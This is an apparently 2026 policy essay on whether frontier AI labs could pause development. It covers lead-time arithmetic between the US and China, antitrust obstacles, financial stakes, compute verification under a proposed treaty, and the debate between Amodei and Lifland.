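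Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes an essay in which Anthropic's research institute expected that the company would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The institute wanted several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. They would have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides.

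The White House's Accord on Super Intelligence provides some of the checking a pause would need, but because it is voluntary, it doesn't penalize a company that continues at full speed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies accepted its commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the government was considering whether to make the accord binding.

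The dilemma remains even if companies fear catastrophe. A company that expects a race with its rival to end in disaster might rate that race far below 1. It would then value an agreement more, but would still gain little by stopping alone if its rival could cause the same disaster.

### How long a lead lasts

The same problem arises between countries. If the United States leads China by L months and slows its own progress by D months, it stays ahead only while

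D < L.

Estimates of L vary. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was 93 days behind the best closed models. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) had estimated that downloadable models in general lagged by about 4.4 months. The AI Futures Project estimated the American lead at four to eight months. These figures use different methods, so they do not show that the gap is closing. Comparisons of published models also leave out whatever laboratories in either country have not released.

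The table applies the formula to three proposals, with a lead of three months, close to Raschka's figure, and one of six:

| Measure, if all American companies adopted it | Delay (D) | Lead left if L = 3 | Lead left if L = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research | About 1 month | 2 months | 5 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 3.5 to 5 months | None: 0.5 to 2 months behind | 1 to 2.5 months |
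| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About 12 months | None: 9 months behind | None: 6 months behind |

The delay figures for the waiting periods come from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) and are for how much later AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work would arrive. Lifland also estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. The figure for the cap, from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), is a rough estimate of how long the cap would delay rapid self-improvement.

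The table probably makes the trade-off look worse than it is, because L depends on D. Chinese developers train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and use algorithms discovered in the United States. If American companies stopped, that help would dry up. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would then take about a year to catch up. Closing a six-month gap in twelve months means moving at half the usual speed. If China lost half a month for every month that the United States gave up, the condition would become

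D / 2 < L,

and a six-month lead would cover a slowdown of up to twelve months. With a three-month lead, the limit would be six.

The American lead over China can also shrink without a pause. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported in July that analysts thought a new Chinese model could cut the lead to weeks. If Chinese agents stole an American company's best model, the lead would immediately fall to almost nothing. A slowdown during which companies improved their security might therefore leave the United States further ahead in the end than a race would.

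An agreement with China could allow a pause of years or even decades, compared with roughly one year for American restrictions alone. But the pause would then last only until the next country caught up, which Scher and colleagues expect within a couple of years unless the agreement covers the whole world.

### Antitrust law

Companies that solve the prisoner's dilemma by agreeing to pause may violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A pact to stop developing and releasing AI models looks much like an agreement to limit output.

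Felstead shows that the features that make a pause work also raise its legal risk. A company that stops on its own faces little risk because it has made no agreement. The riskiest version of the 2023 plan is a contract between rivals that requires them to notify each other and penalizes those who break it. Separate contracts between each company and a single auditor are safer, but a failed test at one company would still stop work at another.

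Arguing that the pause protects the public may not help against an antitrust suit. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might treat AI differently, because the people at risk are mostly not customers or sellers. But a company's lawyers also have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government approves the pause.

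A law requiring developers to stop when a model passes a certain threshold would most reliably avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could act sooner by publishing guidance on cooperation for safety, though it would not bind the states or private plaintiffs. The agencies have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors.

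A general exemption would let a few large companies use "safety" as cover for keeping prices high or shutting out newcomers. The exemption would therefore have to be narrow and written before the companies needed it.

### The money at stake

About 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and a record third of Americans' wealth is in those shares, according to Axios. A pause that caused prices to fall would therefore hurt millions of savers as well as the companies. In the data-centre disputes, the costs of a moratorium fell mainly on developers and construction workers, whereas an AI pause could impose costs on much of the electorate.

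The companies also have revenue to protect. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annual revenue rate had passed $65 billion by August 2026. A pause on training need not interrupt those sales. Under the AI Futures Project's first two options, companies would have more computing power for customers than before and could sell more access to their existing models.

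That protection would not last, because cheaper models would catch up if the best American ones stopped improving. In September Mozilla found that the best downloadable model scored almost as well as the leading closed one at 60% of the price. A company that paused for longer than its lead would have to cut prices or lose customers, so the limit that a pause be shorter than the lead (D < L) applies to companies as well as countries.

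Some people fear that investment in AI would never recover from a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI's rapid progress depends on a surge of investment, which depends on market sentiment. A pause would break that momentum and probably bring an "AI winter", a long period with little funding. In wolajacy's view, never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction.

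Katja Grace (2026) disagrees in *Live disagreements with people around me*. She thinks people are unlikely to forget about a technology if it is as valuable as its supporters say. Her argument is stronger for a pause of months, after which the chips, the engineers and the demand would still be there. But a long halt can raise the cost of starting again, as American nuclear power showed.

### What inspectors can check

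Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few factories can make and which use a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate the chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, power consumption, intelligence and inspections. Their treaty would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

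A rough calculation shows why the limit is so low. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. If a secret project got half of that from 16 chips, it would reach the treaty's prohibited level after

10^24 / (16 × 0.5 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds,

or about four years. But if algorithms continued to improve threefold each year, then after three years the same chips could train an equally capable model in less than two months. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters, and eventually for ordinary computers.

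After finding the chips, inspectors would also have to determine how they are being used. With current technology, they need continuing physical access to a data centre to tell whether it is training a new model or serving customers with an old one. Engineers are in the early stages of developing tamper-resistant mechanisms that would let the chips report this themselves.

Checks inside a cooperative country are easier. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job on their chips, including who ran it and for how long, and publish how much computing power went to each purpose. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to improve capabilities and 19% to serve customers. An independent auditor would verify the totals. Anthropic already admits evaluators with employee-like access, and evaluators like these could do the auditing. Employees could also report a company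 that lied.

Safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research because much of it also makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish whatever they do with the computing power set aside for safety. A company that used this computing power to improve its models would bear the full expense but share the benefit with every competitor. However, companies might then keep their best methods out of safety research to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to their actual models.

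Even perfect detection would not stop a government from breaking the treaty openly. The drafters would have members respond first with diplomacy and sanctions, then allow them to escalate to disrupting the project. That threat would be far less credible against China or the United States than against a smaller country. If chips kept accumulating during a long pause, a breakdown could also become more dangerous, because whoever defected could put all of them to work at once. The AI Futures Project has proposed that international deals leave each side able to destroy the other's computing power.

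### Amodei's case against a pause and the case for one now

Amodei repeated in his November essay that he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully companies train, test and monitor their models, rather than being a fixed probability, and that the right choices can make it very small. On this view, developers need enough time to take those precautions but do not need to stop.

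Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project the next day, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that it is serious. American negotiators would then push hard for an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and they would then go as slowly as they could without losing their lead. The group's position has hardened since the summer, when some members were sure that aggressive pacing would already help and others thought its effect would be neutral or slightly positive.

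The two sides disagree most about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks researchers need many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, even with AI's help. The United States may be able to slow down for one year without losing its lead, but it cannot do so for ten. Anyone who accepts Lifland's estimate therefore has to want a deal with China, which can be treated as a useful addition under Amodei's.

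In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes the ability to make AI safe, the ability to measure its risk and the ability to hold it back when necessary. Amodei's plan depends heavily on measuring risk, because evaluators and regulators have to recognise when a model needs more work. If their measurements are as unreliable as Westover thinks, stopping early is safer than waiting for a warning.

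Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is a good argument against a long pause by the United States alone. It is weaker against a pause shorter than the American lead, and it doesn't apply to one that China verifiably joins. Under Lifland's plan, China could use the talks to catch up, and the United States would lose its lead and get nothing in return. American officials could not know in advance whether this would happen. But Westover points out that a promise to stop later, once AI becomes dangerous, is hard for others to believe, whereas a pause now that requires sacrifice is evidence of good faith. Pausing now would also leave more time to negotiate.

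The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order a slowdown with almost no preparation, although some versions might need Congress. The obstacle is then political, and milder proposals have not yet overcome it either. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's plan for legislation met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". A full pause would presumably fare worse.

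### Where earlier moratoria are a poor guide

Frontier AI would in some ways be easier to suspend than the technologies that governments failed to suspend. Only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, whereas hundreds of developers can build a data centre and any shipowner can dump iron into the sea. The hardware is expensive, comes from a few suppliers and fills large buildings. The largest data centres are therefore much easier to find than small underground nuclear tests were, although it is harder to establish what happens inside them.

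Like the recombinant DNA pause, an AI pause could produce useful knowledge. Researchers could spend it studying existing models, which Amodei calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight". It is unclear whether lessons from today's models will hold for much more capable ones.

The earlier moratoria are poor comparisons for an AI pause because they put less profit at risk. The biologists gave up experiments whose commercial value was still some years away, and the seed companies lost sales in one region. The AI companies would be holding back products that already earn tens of billions of dollars a year, while competing with one another, foreign firms and free models. The nuclear powers gave up something they valued highly when they paused bomb tests, but the tests earned no revenue and the pause didn't threaten anyone's savings.

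Speed is the larger difference. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles about every four months. The EU took almost four years from proposing its AI Act to applying the first prohibitions. If the trend held for that long, AI systems could complete tasks nearly 3,000 times longer when a similar law took effect than when it was proposed.
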